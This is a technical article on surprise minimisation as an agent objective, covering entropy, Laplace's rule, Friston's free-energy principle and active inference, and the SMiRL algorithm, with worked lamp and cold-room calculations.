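# Surprise minimisation as a goal for agents: the free-energy principle, SMiRL and their limits

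## Surprise, and three ways an agent can lower it

Surprise minimisation is a proposed goal for agents. An agent with this goal acts to get observations that its own model of the world makes probable. In neuroscience, Karl Friston's free-energy principle describes living things as staying alive by keeping to the narrow range of conditions they expect. In machine learning, the idea offers a way to train a program without specifying a task. In *SMiRL* (Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents only for reaching states that were familiar from their recent experience, and the agents learned to clear rows in Tetris and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling.

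An agent that minimises surprise would have little to do in a world that never changed. But the weather changes and other agents move about, and each change brings observations to which the agent's model gave low probability. The agent therefore has a reason to interfere with whatever causes the change. We can work out how strong that reason is, and what kind of interference it favours, from a few definitions and a calculation about a lamp.

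### Surprise, entropy and the model's error

In this field, the surprise of an observation x is −ln q(x), the negative natural logarithm of the probability q(x) that a model gives it, measured in nats. An observation that the model treats as certain has a surprise of 0, one with even odds has 0.69 nats, a one-in-a-hundred event has 4.6, and an event the model considers impossible has infinite surprise. The probabilities of successive observations multiply, so the surprise of a sequence is the sum of the surprises at each step. Surprise depends on the model as well as the event. A tram arriving at 8.04 carries almost no surprise if the model includes the timetable, and much more if it doesn't.

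Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution under an accurate model of it. If the outcomes have true probabilities p(x), then

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Claude Shannon named this quantity entropy in 1948, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. He showed that, apart from a change of unit, only this formula meets three modest requirements: it varies smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and adds up correctly when one choice is split into two successive ones. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. A lamp that is on half the time has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats per step, while one that is on nine steps in ten has an entropy of 0.33. Shannon also proved that the surprise per symbol in a long sequence is almost certainly very close to the entropy, so an agent that keeps watching a random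 process cannot expect its average surprise to stay well below that value.

Real models are seldom accurate. When the truth is p and the model is q, the average surprise is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) ln q(x). Adding and subtracting ln p(x) inside the sum splits it into two parts:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

Average surprise equals entropy plus the model's error. The error, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, because ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which is at most zero. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. If a lamp is on half the time and a model gives "on" a probability of 0.9, the average surprise is 1.20 nats per step, of which 0.69 is the lamp's entropy and 0.51 is the model's error.

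A consequence is that average surprise can never fall below entropy. Berseth and colleagues build on this inequality: an agent that pushes its average surprise down is lowering a ceiling on the entropy of the states it visits, and the ceiling touches the entropy itself when the model is accurate. (Variational free energy, the central quantity in Friston's theory, is an upper bound too, in that case on surprise.)

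For continuous quantities, surprise can be negative and depends on the units of measurement. A thermometer reading can take any value in a range, and the probability of any exact value is zero. The model therefore gives a probability density, meaning probability per degree, which can exceed 1. Its logarithm is then positive and the surprise negative. If a room's temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of a tenth of a degree, the density at the peak is about 4 per degree, so the surprise of the most likely reading is −1.4 nats. The entropy of the whole distribution is −0.9 nats. Recording the same temperatures in thousandths of a degree raises the entropy to 6.0 nats. Shannon pointed out that the entropy of a continuous quantity measures randomness relative to the chosen coordinates, but the difference between two entropies stays the same when the units change.

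So a negative figure is informative only when compared with another behaviour's figure in the same units. On TakeCover, a shooting game in which enemies throw fireballs at the player, Berseth and colleagues estimated an entropy of −5.9 for an agent that acted at random and −13.2 for one that minimised surprise, a drop of 7.3. Continuous surprise also has no lower limit. As the spread of a bell curve shrinks towards zero, its entropy falls indefinitely, so a perfectly motionless state would earn an unbounded reward unless the designer sets a minimum spread.

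### Policies, rewards and the noisy television

Researchers mostly turn these ideas into behaviour using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard set-up. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The agent learns by searching for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

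An agent's reward normally comes from a task, such as points in a game. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* defines an intrinsic reward as one the agent computes from the states, actions or events it experiences, without prior knowledge of the particular tasks its environment will contain. Surprise can serve as an intrinsic reward because an agent with a model can always compute it, and a designer can give it either sign. SMiRL rewards the agent with the logarithm of the probability that its model gives to each new state, which is the negative of surprise. With the opposite sign, the agent earns more for states that are rare or badly predicted, so it seeks novelty. Novelty-seeking is the older choice, and it is more common because it drives an agent to explore places it would otherwise never reach.

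Novelty-seeking has a well-known weakness, the noisy-television problem. If the environment contains a screen of random static, every frame is new and watching never makes the next one predictable, so the agent keeps collecting reward in front of it. The static may already be playing when the agent arrives, or the agent's own actions may turn it on by accident. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the failure to confusing uncertainty that more data would remove with irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which would remain even with infinite data. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the effect in a small world of rooms, one of which contained noise that the agent could not influence. An agent with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent pursuing a goal.

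For a surprise-minimising agent the same television is a steady drain on reward. It can walk out, or it can turn the set off.

### A lamp and a simple way of predicting it

Replace the television with something small enough to calculate by hand. An agent watches a lamp for 100 steps. At each step the lamp is on or off at random with equal odds, which the agent does not know. It predicts the next step from what it has seen so far:

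p(on) = (times on + 1) / (steps + 2)

This is Laplace's add-one rule. It gives "on" a probability of one half before the first step and 4/6 after three "on" steps out of four. *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry* (2015) notes that the rule is equivalent to starting with a uniform prior, which treats every possible bias of the lamp as equally likely. Adding one to each count keeps both probabilities above zero. With raw frequencies, an agent that saw the lamp on at step one would give "off" a probability of zero, and its surprise at the first "off" would be infinite.

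The total surprise has a neat closed form. Over T steps the denominators run 2, 3, 4 and so on up to T + 1, whatever happens. Each time the lamp is on, the numerator is one more than the number of earlier "on" steps, so n such steps contribute 1 × 2 × … × n, and the "off" steps contribute a similar product. The probability of the whole sequence is therefore n!(T − n)!/(T + 1)!, and its surprise is

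total surprise = ln [(T + 1) × C(T, n)]

where C(T, n) is the number of ways to choose n steps out of T. The sequence on, off, on makes a quick check: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 is 1/12, and 4 × C(3, 2) is 12. Bhatt and Kim (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information*, state the same formula. The order of the "on" and "off" steps drops out and only their number matters, which makes it easy to compare one course of events with another.

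| What the agent observes over 100 steps | "On" steps | Total surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Random flicker throughout | 50 | 71.4 |
| Flicker for 50 steps (25 on), then off | 25 | 58.5 |
| Flicker for 10 steps (5 on), then off | 5 | 22.8 |
| Flicker for 10 steps (7 on), then off | 7 | 28.1 |
| Flicker for 10 steps (7 on), then on | 97 | 16.6 |
| Off from the first step | 0 | 4.6 |

Berseth and colleagues used a model like the lamp's for an agent that played Tetris on a board of 4 by 10 squares. They gave each square its own probability of being filled, just as the lamp has a probability of being on, and added up the surprise over all forty squares. The only difference was that they estimated the probabilities from plain frequencies instead of the add-one rule.

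### Predicting, avoiding, controlling

Average surprise is entropy plus the model's error, so an agent can lower it only by reducing one or both of these. Better prediction reduces the error. Over 100 steps, a predictor that knew from the start that the lamp had even odds would accumulate 100 × ln 2, or 69.3 nats, of surprise. The add-one agent accumulates 71.4 nats when the lamp is on for exactly half the steps. Its ignorance of the odds therefore adds only about 2 nats, and no predictor can remove the other 69. The removable share does not grow with time. Bhatt and Kim show that the add-one rule's expected excess over the entropy grows no faster than about the logarithm of the number of steps, while the entropy of a random lamp grows in direct proportion to that number.

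Prediction can lower surprise much further when the lamp only seems random. Suppose the lamp strictly alternates between on and off. The add-one rule counts 50 "on" steps and gives a total surprise of 71.4 nats, the same as for true noise, because it uses only totals. An agent that keeps separate tallies for what follows "on" and what follows "off" soon learns the pattern, and its total surprise is 8.5 nats. If the same agent switched the lamp off after ten steps and held it off, the total would be about 22.0 nats, so an agent with a good enough model has no motive here to touch the switch. How much surprise is irreducible for an agent therefore depends partly on how good its model is, and a crude model gives an agent a motive to control things that it could learn to predict with a better one.

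Training cannot remove the prediction error caused by real noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world of 30 by 30 cells in which some cells always behave the same way and others show 200 fresh coin flips on every visit. On the coin-flip cells, the prediction error cannot fall below about 7.07 on the paper's distance measure, regardless of training.

Once its model is accurate, an agent can lower its average surprise further only by lowering the entropy of what it observes. It can avoid the source of variation, or control it by stopping the variation. With the lamp, avoidance means turning to face a dark wall, and control means switching the lamp off. An action counts as avoidance if the variation continues afterwards, and as control if it stops. Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a robot that stands outdoors in changing weather and builds itself a shelter. Building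 the shelter takes a lot of purposeful work, but it is still avoidance because the storm continues outside. Hugessen and colleagues give an example of control, in which they rewarded an agent for low surprise in a small world where butterflies fly about at random. The agent learned to catch the butterflies, which stopped their movement. The same kind of agent, when rewarded for high surprise instead, left them alone.

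All this assumes that something changes on its own. Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable when disruptive events increase the variety of states even though the agent does nothing purposeful. They argue that the real world is mostly unstable, whereas many standard test environments are not. A lamp that stays off unless somebody presses the switch is a stable environment. An agent that does nothing accumulates 4.6 nats of surprise over 100 steps, all of it from learning that the lamp does not change, and it has nothing to gain by acting.

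### What the arithmetic favours

Control takes time to reduce surprise. Suppose the lamp flickers for ten steps, five of them on, and the agent then holds it off. At step 11, the agent's model still gives "off" a probability of one half, so surprise is 0.69 nats, the same as before. Each "off" makes the next one more probable, and surprise falls to 0.62 nats at step 12 and 0.06 at step 100. Compared with continued flicker, the agent's total surprise is 2.5 nats lower by step 20, 7.0 lower by step 30 and 48.6 lower by step 100.

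Suppose the switch is in another room, and the unfamiliar sights on the way add 5 nats of surprise. The agent should stay put if the episode lasts 20 steps, but go to the switch if it lasts 30. A steep discount on later rewards has much the same effect as a short episode. Berseth and colleagues make a similar point about their robot, which meets unfamiliar states while it builds the shelter but makes up for the added surprise afterwards. Delay also adds surprise. An agent that lets the lamp flicker for 50 steps before it acts ends on 58.5 nats, a modest improvement on 71.4, partly because the long history of flicker remains in its model and keeps the probability of "off" low.

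Whether the agent holds the lamp on or off depends only on how often each state has occurred. If five of the first ten steps were on, holding it on and holding it off produce the same total surprise. If seven were on, holding it on produces 16.6 nats in total and holding it off produces 28.1. Both totals are much lower than if the lamp were left to flicker. The agent has no preference for light in any ordinary sense, though from the outside it now looks as if it does. A lamp with even odds gives a split of seven to three or wider in about a third of ten-step runs, so the apparent preference may well be an accident of the first few steps. With three "on" steps instead of seven, the agent would have worked just as hard to keep the room dark. The calculation does not include whether a lit lamp is useful to anybody, so if the objective is to produce behaviour that people want, the desirable state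 must already be the more frequent one, or the designer must put it into the model beforehand.

Looking away is the easiest of the agent's options, and it can score as well as controlling the lamp does. Suppose that the agent's sensor reports only "light" or "no light". After ten steps, with the lamp on for five of them, the agent turns to the dark wall. The sensor then reports "no light" at every step, and the total surprise is 22.8 nats, the same as if the agent had switched the lamp off. The rewards are equal because the observations are identical, even though the lamp is still flickering. If turning round takes less effort than walking to the switch, a learning algorithm will tend to find that solution first.

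The tie depends on how the designer has set up the sensor. Suppose it can also report "wall", and the add-one rule is extended to three outcomes, so that each has probability (count + 1)/(steps + 3). Watching the flicker to the end now produces 75.3 nats of surprise. Turning to the wall produces 44.6, because "wall" is a new observation that the agent has to get used to, while switching the lamp off produces only 26.7, because "off" is already familiar. Control now produces 18 nats less surprise than avoidance, although only the list of possible readings has changed. Berseth and colleagues remark that the choice of what an agent observes strongly influences its behaviour, and suggest that designers might set tasks this way instead of writing a reward. A careless choice of observations can therefore also set a task nobody intended.

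Taken to its extreme, looking away leads to the dark-room problem, the objection that a surprise-minimising agent should find an unchanging place and stay there. Berseth and colleagues saw a milder version in their SMiRL experiments. In the shooting games, agents learned to end each episode as soon as possible, because each restart brought back a similar opening scene. The agents learned to dodge fireballs only after the experimenters blocked this strategy.

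## The free-energy principle: acting to make expected observations come true

The agent that watched the lamp began with no preference for light or dark, so the first few flickers determined which one it tried to maintain. But an animal such as a fish would not try to stay on a riverbank just because it spent its first ten minutes there. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, explains the difference by supposing that a living thing starts with a model in which the conditions it needs are already probable. It then acts, as the lamp agent did, to avoid improbable observations. This general claim is called the free-energy principle, and the account of perception and action built on it is called active inference.

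### What staying alive requires

The question behind the principle is how an organism puts off the disorder that any system falls into when left to itself. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked this in *What Is Life?* (1944). His answer, quoted in *Information and Self-Organization II*, was that it "feeds upon negative entropy", meaning that it takes order from its surroundings to make up for the disorder it produces by living. Schrödinger added that for an audience of physicists he would have written about free energy instead. He meant the thermodynamic quantity, roughly the energy available to do work. Friston's free energy is a different, statistical quantity with a similar formula.

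W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, treated survival as a control problem. In his account, an animal lives as long as a few essential variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, stay within limits. Behaviour is adaptive if it brings them back within those limits when something pushes them out.

Friston replaced the limits with probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) starts from the observation that a given kind of creature can exist in only a small fraction of the states it might be in. A fish, for example, cannot survive if it is often out of water. The creature therefore keeps returning to the same few states, so the distribution of its states has low entropy. If it spends time in each state in proportion to that state's probability, this entropy equals its average surprise over a long life,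 measured against the probabilities typical of its kind. Cold, hunger and predators keep pushing the creature towards improbable states, so one that survives must be doing something that keeps its long-run surprise low.

An animal cannot inspect its own state directly and must rely on sensory signals. Friston and colleagues show that the entropy of its states can be no greater than the entropy of its signals minus a term for how sensitively the signals respond to the states. Steady sensations are therefore necessary for keeping the animal's state steady, but they are not enough, because an animal with dull senses might not detect changes in its condition. Friston and colleagues assume that natural selection has given animals senses good enough to avoid this problem.

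The argument is strong because it assumes little about the creature. The creature only has to behave as if it kept surprise low, without calculating probabilities or wanting anything, and creatures that failed to do so did not survive. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) extended the claim from animals to any randomly changing system with a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. The skin is the usual example. He argued that the inner states of such a system will appear to model the outside world and to act on it in ways that keep the system intact.

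The same modesty limits what the argument can explain. Friston and colleagues admit that it is close to a circle: a kind of creature exists because its entropy is low, and its entropy is low because it exists. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, therefore separate the principle, which they derive from assumptions about any system that persists, from the process theory, which is a hypothesis about what brains compute. Only the process theory makes predictions about neurons and behaviour that could turn out false. (Biological tests, and mathematical objections to the principle itself, come later.)

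### A stand-in for surprise that an agent can compute

Minimising surprise directly is difficult in practice because calculating it can require a very large sum. In active inference the agent has a generative model, a joint probability p(o, s) of observations o and the hidden states s that cause them. To find how surprising an observation is, the agent must add up p(o, s) over every possible hidden state. This is trivial with two hidden states, but thirty hidden causes that can each be on or off have more than a billion combinations, and the agent would have to repeat the sum for each observation.

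Variational free energy avoids the sum. The agent keeps an approximate set of beliefs, q(s), about the hidden state, and computes

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

Both ingredients are things the agent has. To see what F has to do with surprise, split the joint probability into p(o) × p(s | o), where p(s | o) is the exact posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner with this model would assign after seeing o. Since p(o) does not depend on s, it comes out of the sum:

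F = −ln p(o) + Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s | o)]

The first term is surprise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's beliefs from the exact posterior, which cannot be negative. Free energy is therefore never less than surprise, and equals it when the beliefs match the posterior. The technique came from statistical physics. Machine learning also uses it, with the sign reversed, as the "evidence lower bound" for training many generative models.

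Perception and action work on different terms. By the time the agent is interpreting an observation, the observation has happened and its surprise is fixed, so a change of belief can shrink only the second term. To lower the first, the agent has to bring about a different observation. A third way of writing the same quantity makes the role of action clearer:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s)

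Free energy has two parts. Complexity is how far the beliefs have moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well they predict the observation. The observation appears only in the accuracy term, so, as Friston and colleagues put it, action can reduce free energy only by sampling what the agent's current beliefs predict.

### A cold room in numbers

An agent is in a room with a sensor that reads either "low" or "high". Its model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the room being warm. The sensor reads low one time in ten in a warm room and eight times in ten in a cold one. This time it reads low.

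The probability of a low reading is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.17, and its surprise is 1.77 nats. If the agent keeps its prior beliefs, its free energy is 2.09 nats. By Bayes' rule, the exact posterior probability that the room is warm is 0.09/0.17, or 0.53. When the agent adopts that belief, the second term becomes zero and free energy falls to 1.77 nats, the minimum the agent can reach by changing its beliefs.

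The agent then lights a fire, and the sensor reads high. Under the same model, a high reading has a probability of 0.83, so its surprise is 0.19.

| Reading | Belief that the room is warm | Surprise (nats) | Error of beliefs (nats) | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90, the prior | 1.77 | 0.32 | 2.09 |
| Low | 0.53, after inference | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| High, after the fire | 0.53, not yet updated | 0.19 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
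| High, after the fire | 0.98, after inference | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

When the reading was low, perception lowered free energy by 0.32 nats, and the fire then lowered surprise by 1.59 nats. The fire also briefly left the agent's beliefs badly out of date, so the agent had to perceive again to get the full benefit. Holding a match under the sensor would have given the same final figures, for the same reason that turning to a dark wall could score as well as switching off the lamp.

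These results depend on the agent's model giving a warm room a probability of 0.9. If the model gave it 0.1 instead, a low reading would have a surprise of 0.31 nats and a high reading 1.31, so an agent that found the fire already burning in the same room would put it out.

### Expectations that work as goals

A person can expect a cold night while wanting a warm one, but active inference represents both expectations and wants as probabilities. Readers who miss this tend to find the theory absurd. "Expected" here means probable under a model that already contains prior preferences, which are probabilities fixed in advance that mark some observations as the ones the agent will seek. Da Costa and colleagues call this an optimism bias. The agent's model treats preferred sensations as more likely than the evidence alone would justify, so it also treats the courses of action that lead to them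 as more plausible.

Physiological set-points fit the scheme. Suppose an animal's model of its own temperature is a bell curve centred on 37 °C with a standard deviation of half a degree. Surprise grows with the square of the distance from the centre, so a temperature of 38 °C carries 2 nats more surprise than 37 °C, and 39 °C carries 8 nats more. If the standard deviation is a quarter of a degree, the same readings carry 8 and 32 nats more. The centre of the curve acts as the goal, and its width sets how strictly the animal holds to it. Blood sugar could have a similar curve, and hunger would then be a surprising signal that eating removes. In 2010 Friston proposed that animals inherit such expectations, so that natural selection determines which states are unsurprising for a species.

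A designer can also turn rewards into probabilities by giving each observation a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The surprise of an observation is then its negative reward plus a constant, so an agent that minimises expected surprise also maximises expected reward. Preferences written as probabilities can therefore express more or less any goal that a reward can, and the instruction to minimise surprise does not determine which goal an agent pursues. Kaplan and Friston (2018), in *Planning and navigation as active inference*, acknowledge that the main task is to explain how an agent's prior beliefs about its behaviour are formed, which is also the subject of the dark-room objection.

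According to the theory, a cold animal lights a fire instead of coming to expect the cold because it expects warmth with high precision. Precision is the inverse of variance and measures how firmly the agent holds an expectation. An expectation weaker than the sensory evidence changes to fit it, but a stronger one persists, and the agent can then remove the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses only by acting.

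Friston and colleagues simulated an agent whose model predicted that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never quite repeats and is a standard example of chaos. Left alone in its environment, the agent would have drifted to a single point and stopped. But it held the expectation with a standard deviation of only 0.00034, so it pushed itself around the looping path, and kept doing so when the experimenters disturbed it with an outside force. When they turned off its action, the same force only moved it around near the resting point.

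### The mountain car

The main experiment in the 2009 paper used the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley and has to park on the hill to its right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the hill on the left and gain speed on the way down. A reinforcement learner would normally solve this by estimating the long-run reward available from each position and speed, but Friston and colleagues wanted to solve it without any reward.

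They first described the outcome they wanted as a narrow bell curve over position and speed, centred on the car at rest in the parking spot. Then they built a training version of the landscape with extra forces that depended on the car's position and speed, and tuned these forces numerically until the car's long-run distribution came as close as possible to the desired one. In this landscape the forces alone carried the car to the parking spot, taking it up the left-hand hill first when necessary.

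The agent moved through the training landscape for 16 trials with its action switched off, while random pushes sent it to different places. It was given the correct form of the equations of motion and only had to estimate their parameters. By the end it had learned, in effect, that in this world it always ends up at the parking spot.

For the test, the experimenters removed the helpful forces, let the agent act and stopped its learning. The car no longer moved as the model predicted, so the agent acted to cancel the difference. The car reversed up the left-hand hill, ran down, climbed to the parking spot, and then kept applying a little force to avoid sliding back. A simulated strong wind hardly disturbed it. The agent had no expectation of wind, so its actions cancelled the push as they would any other prediction error.

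Friston and colleagues then lowered the precision of the learned expectations step by step. At first the car rocked cautiously back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. At lower precision it got stuck in a repetitive movement at the bottom of the valley, and finally it stopped working against gravity. They suggest that dopamine may encode this kind of precision in the brain, and that a shortage of it may explain the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease. A toy car can't establish that, but the simulation does show that an agent can keep the same expectation about where it "ought" to end up and still not act on it when its confidence in that expectation is too low.

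The experimenters put the desired behaviour into the agent, and they acknowledge the objection that "we have done all the hard work" by creating the training landscape. They reply that the agent itself never has to optimise a policy; it only learns to perceive, and the desired states exist in the minds of its trainers. That is a fair description of the agent, but the search for the helpful forces had already done much of what a reward-driven learner would have had to do for itself. Firm expectations about motion were enough to make the agent pursue a goal indirectly and despite wind. The experimenters argue that an animal has no separate set of desired states, only the states that animals of its kind frequent. A robot has no such history, so it needs somebody to supply its expectations or a way to acquire its own, as in SMiRL.

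### Scoring plans with expected free energy

The car in 2009 reacted from moment to moment to the difference between predicted and sensed motion, without comparing plans. The motion it had learned already included backing up first. In later versions of active inference, agents plan explicitly. Variational free energy is not enough for this because it scores an observation that has already arrived, while a plan has to be judged on observations that may never come.

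The score that active inference gives to a plan is its expected free energy, G. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, write it with three terms. For a plan π,

G(π) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − E[KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))] − E[KL(q(θ | o, s, π) ‖ q(θ))]

Here E is an average over what the agent predicts will happen under the plan, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, C stands for the agent's preferences, and θ for its model's parameters. The agent favours plans with a low G.

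The first term is the expected surprise of future observations under the prior preferences. It is low when the plan is likely to lead to preferred observations. Kaplan and Friston call the negative of this term "extrinsic value".

The second term is the information about hidden states that the agent expects to gain from the plan. It measures how much the agent expects its beliefs about the current situation to change once it sees the result. Because the term has a minus sign, a larger expected change makes the plan more attractive. This term is known in the literature as salience.

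The third term does the same for the parameters, which describe how the world works in general rather than its current state. Kaplan and Friston call this term novelty, the appeal of finding out what would happen "if I did that". It falls towards zero once an agent watching a noisy television has learned that the static is random, unlike the reward that keeps a novelty-seeking agent watching.

In the cold-room example, the agent believes after the low reading that the room is warm with a probability of 0.53. Relative to the same preferences as before, a high reading has a surprise of 0.19 nats and a low one 1.77. The agent could read the sensor again. It predicts a low reading with a probability of 0.43, so the expected surprise is 0.87. A second reading should also reduce its uncertainty about the room by 0.28 nats, which brings G down to 0.59. Alternatively, the agent could light a fire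 that is certain to warm the room. The sensor would still read low one time in ten, so the expected surprise is 0.34. The agent would learn nothing about the room from the reading, because it already knows that the room will be warm, so G stays at 0.34. The agent lights the fire because that action has the lower G.

The third term doesn't matter in either plan, because the agent knows how fires and sensors behave. Suppose instead that it has some unfamiliar wood and considers every probability of the wood catching fire equally likely. It can then expect to gain 0.19 nats of information about the wood from a first attempt to light it. After eight successes and two failures, it can expect only 0.04 nats from another attempt. As the agent learns, this kind of curiosity fades and its preferences increasingly determine what it does.

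Many papers rearrange the first two terms into risk plus ambiguity. Risk is how far the observations expected under a plan diverge from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is how noisy the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. For the second reading of the sensor, risk is 0.18 and ambiguity is 0.41, which again add up to 0.59.

Kaplan and Friston motivate the formula for expected free energy by pointing out that expected surprise is uncertainty, so an agent that minimises surprise over time should choose plans that resolve uncertainty. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) states that variational free energy, unlike expected free energy, is a bound on surprise. Researchers dispute whether expected free energy follows from the free-energy principle.

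### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all recent agents labelled active inference use this score, but seldom all of it. *AXIOM* (2025) describes one of the most capable, a program that learns simple video games from the screen in 10,000 steps of play. It divides the picture into objects, learns how they move and collide, and simulates the outcomes of many sequences of actions. Its preference term is the log-probability of the game's reward, so unlike the mountain car, this agent uses reward, which it treats as something to expect. Its information term covers only the parameters of the part of the model that predicts how objects interact.

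AXIOM had a higher average score than two strong reinforcement-learning programs, BBF and DreamerV3, in six of ten games. It tied with the better of them in two and did worse than both in the other two. Its designers also ran it without the information term, the part of the formula that is supposed to set active inference apart from plain reward-seeking. Over these short runs, the version without the term had the higher average in eight of the ten games, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In Cross, removing the term raised the average from −68 to −7. The designers' explanation is that the term sends the agent to informative places where it loses points. In Bounce, however, removing it cut the average from 27 to 8.

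In *JAXbounce*, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) leave it out of their main experiments. Their agent moves a bat to meet a falling ball, and its preference is a bell curve over a collision signal, centred on 1. They tuned the signal to peak at about 0.5 on perfect contact, so the preferred observation never occurs. The preference only has to make closer contact less surprising than a miss. At each step the agent typically simulates 300 random plans up to 100 steps ahead, picks the one with the lowest expected free energy and carries out its first action. Because the agent knows how the ball and bat move, it has nothing to explore.

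To make the information term matter, they added friction that the agent could not observe. The agent's estimate of it started at 0.25 and converged to the true value of 0.35. But they also multiplied the preference term by five and capped the information term, neither of which the formula prescribes. They report no matching run without the information term, so it is hard to tell whether the agent sought the information out or picked it up while playing.

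Other designs keep different parts of the standard formula. *BRAIN* (2026), an agent that divides the capacity of a mobile network among its users, scores an action by expected surprise under a model of preferred observations and by expected information about the network's hidden state. The agent in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) has preferences over its own internal estimates of the world instead of over observations, because it plans entirely in terms of those estimates. It uses the disagreement among several copies of its model as a substitute for information gain. Furutanpey and Dustdar depart furthest from the original idea. They give every observation the same preference, so expected surprise no longer distinguishes between plans, and keep only the information about parameters, which they estimate from how often the agent has tried each action in each state. They also add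 a penalty for unpredictable outcomes that is not in the standard formula.

*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that active-inference agents often match classical reinforcement learning on standard tests, but that most of them still depend on a learned model of the world and on explicit planning. This approach takes a lot of computation, with one trial of the bat-and-ball game requiring about 4.5 million passes through the agent's model. It also differs from Friston's original picture, in which perception and action both come from reducing one quantity. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) point out in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that the principle implies an agent should infer its plan just as it infers its beliefs, whereas existing agents mostly use search procedures that engineers designed for planning.

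## SMiRL: learning from its own history what to keep stable

The mountain car, the bat-and-ball agent and AXIOM all got their preferences from their designers, but a SMiRL agent does not. It starts each episode with no expectations beyond the state it is in, and builds them from what happens next. Berseth and colleagues first posted the method in 2019 and presented the final version at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021.

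### Why order might be the harder thing to achieve

Novelty-seeking works well in many video games because little happens until the player acts, so an agent can see new things only by getting better at playing. Berseth and colleagues argue that in an unstable environment, new experiences come even to an agent that does nothing. The agent can then get a reward for novelty without any skill, but it needs skill to stay warm, fed and upright. In *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, Berseth (2020) gives the example of cities, which people build and supply with water, food and power largely to shield themselves from heat, cold and storms.

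If keeping order takes skill, a reward for order alone might teach an agent useful skills. Berseth and colleagues rely on disruption to rule out easy solutions such as staying in a single state forever. That is plausible for a robot on a windy ledge, but less so for one that can move somewhere sheltered and stay there.

An unstable environment in this sense still follows fixed rules. Berseth and colleagues explain that random disturbances may strike in any state, but that their probabilities do not change over time. Similarly, the weather varies from day to day while the climate stays the same. Reinforcement learning relies on this, because a policy learned in earlier episodes is of little use if the rules have changed since.

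### The algorithm

Each episode begins with a history that contains only the starting state. The agent fits a density model to it and then repeats four steps:

1. The policy chooses an action.
2. The environment moves to a new state, which the agent observes.
3. The agent receives as its reward the logarithm of the probability that the current density gives to this state.
4. The agent adds the state to its history and refits the density.

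When the episode ends, the agent discards the history and the density but keeps the policy, which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts to earn more reward in future episodes. Berseth and colleagues compare each episode to a new lifetime. The agent carries over a skill in making its surroundings familiar, but no memory of which surroundings were familiar before.

The agent calculates the reward before it refits the density. If it refitted the density first, a new state would raise its own probability before the agent scored it, and a sudden change would lower the reward less than it should.

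The density describes only how often states occur, not which state follows which, so it has the same limitation as the add-one rule, which could not capture the alternating lamp's pattern. Berseth uses this to explain how SMiRL can work alongside a curiosity bonus. The bonus he added rewards errors in predicting what comes next, whereas SMiRL penalises rare states, so an agent can seek one kind of surprise while avoiding the other.

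### Where the reward comes from

Berseth and colleagues set out to find the policy whose states have the lowest entropy. Let d(sₜ) be the probability that an agent following a given policy is in state sₜ at step t. The agent cannot calculate d, because that would require knowing every way an episode might unfold. It does have a density p, with parameters θ, fitted to the states it has seen. Average surprise is never less than entropy, so at each step the surprise under p is an upper bound on the entropy of d. Adding up the steps gives

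Σ H(d(sₜ)) = −Σ E[ln d(sₜ)] ≤ −Σ E[ln p(sₜ | θₜ₋₁)]

where E is an average over the states the policy leads to. To lower the right-hand side, the agent has to raise the expected sum of

r(sₜ) = ln p(sₜ | θₜ₋₁)

which is a reward that it can compute at every step.

The derivation treats the density as independent of the episode, but SMiRL fits it to earlier states of the same episode, which changes what the sum bounds. Suppose a lamp randomly comes on or stays off at the first step, and the agent then keeps it that way for the rest of 100 steps. Over many episodes the lamp is on half the time at every step, so the entropies on the left add up to 69.3 nats. Within any one episode, however, the add-one predictor accumulates only 4.6 nats of surprise, far below the total it is supposed to bound from above.

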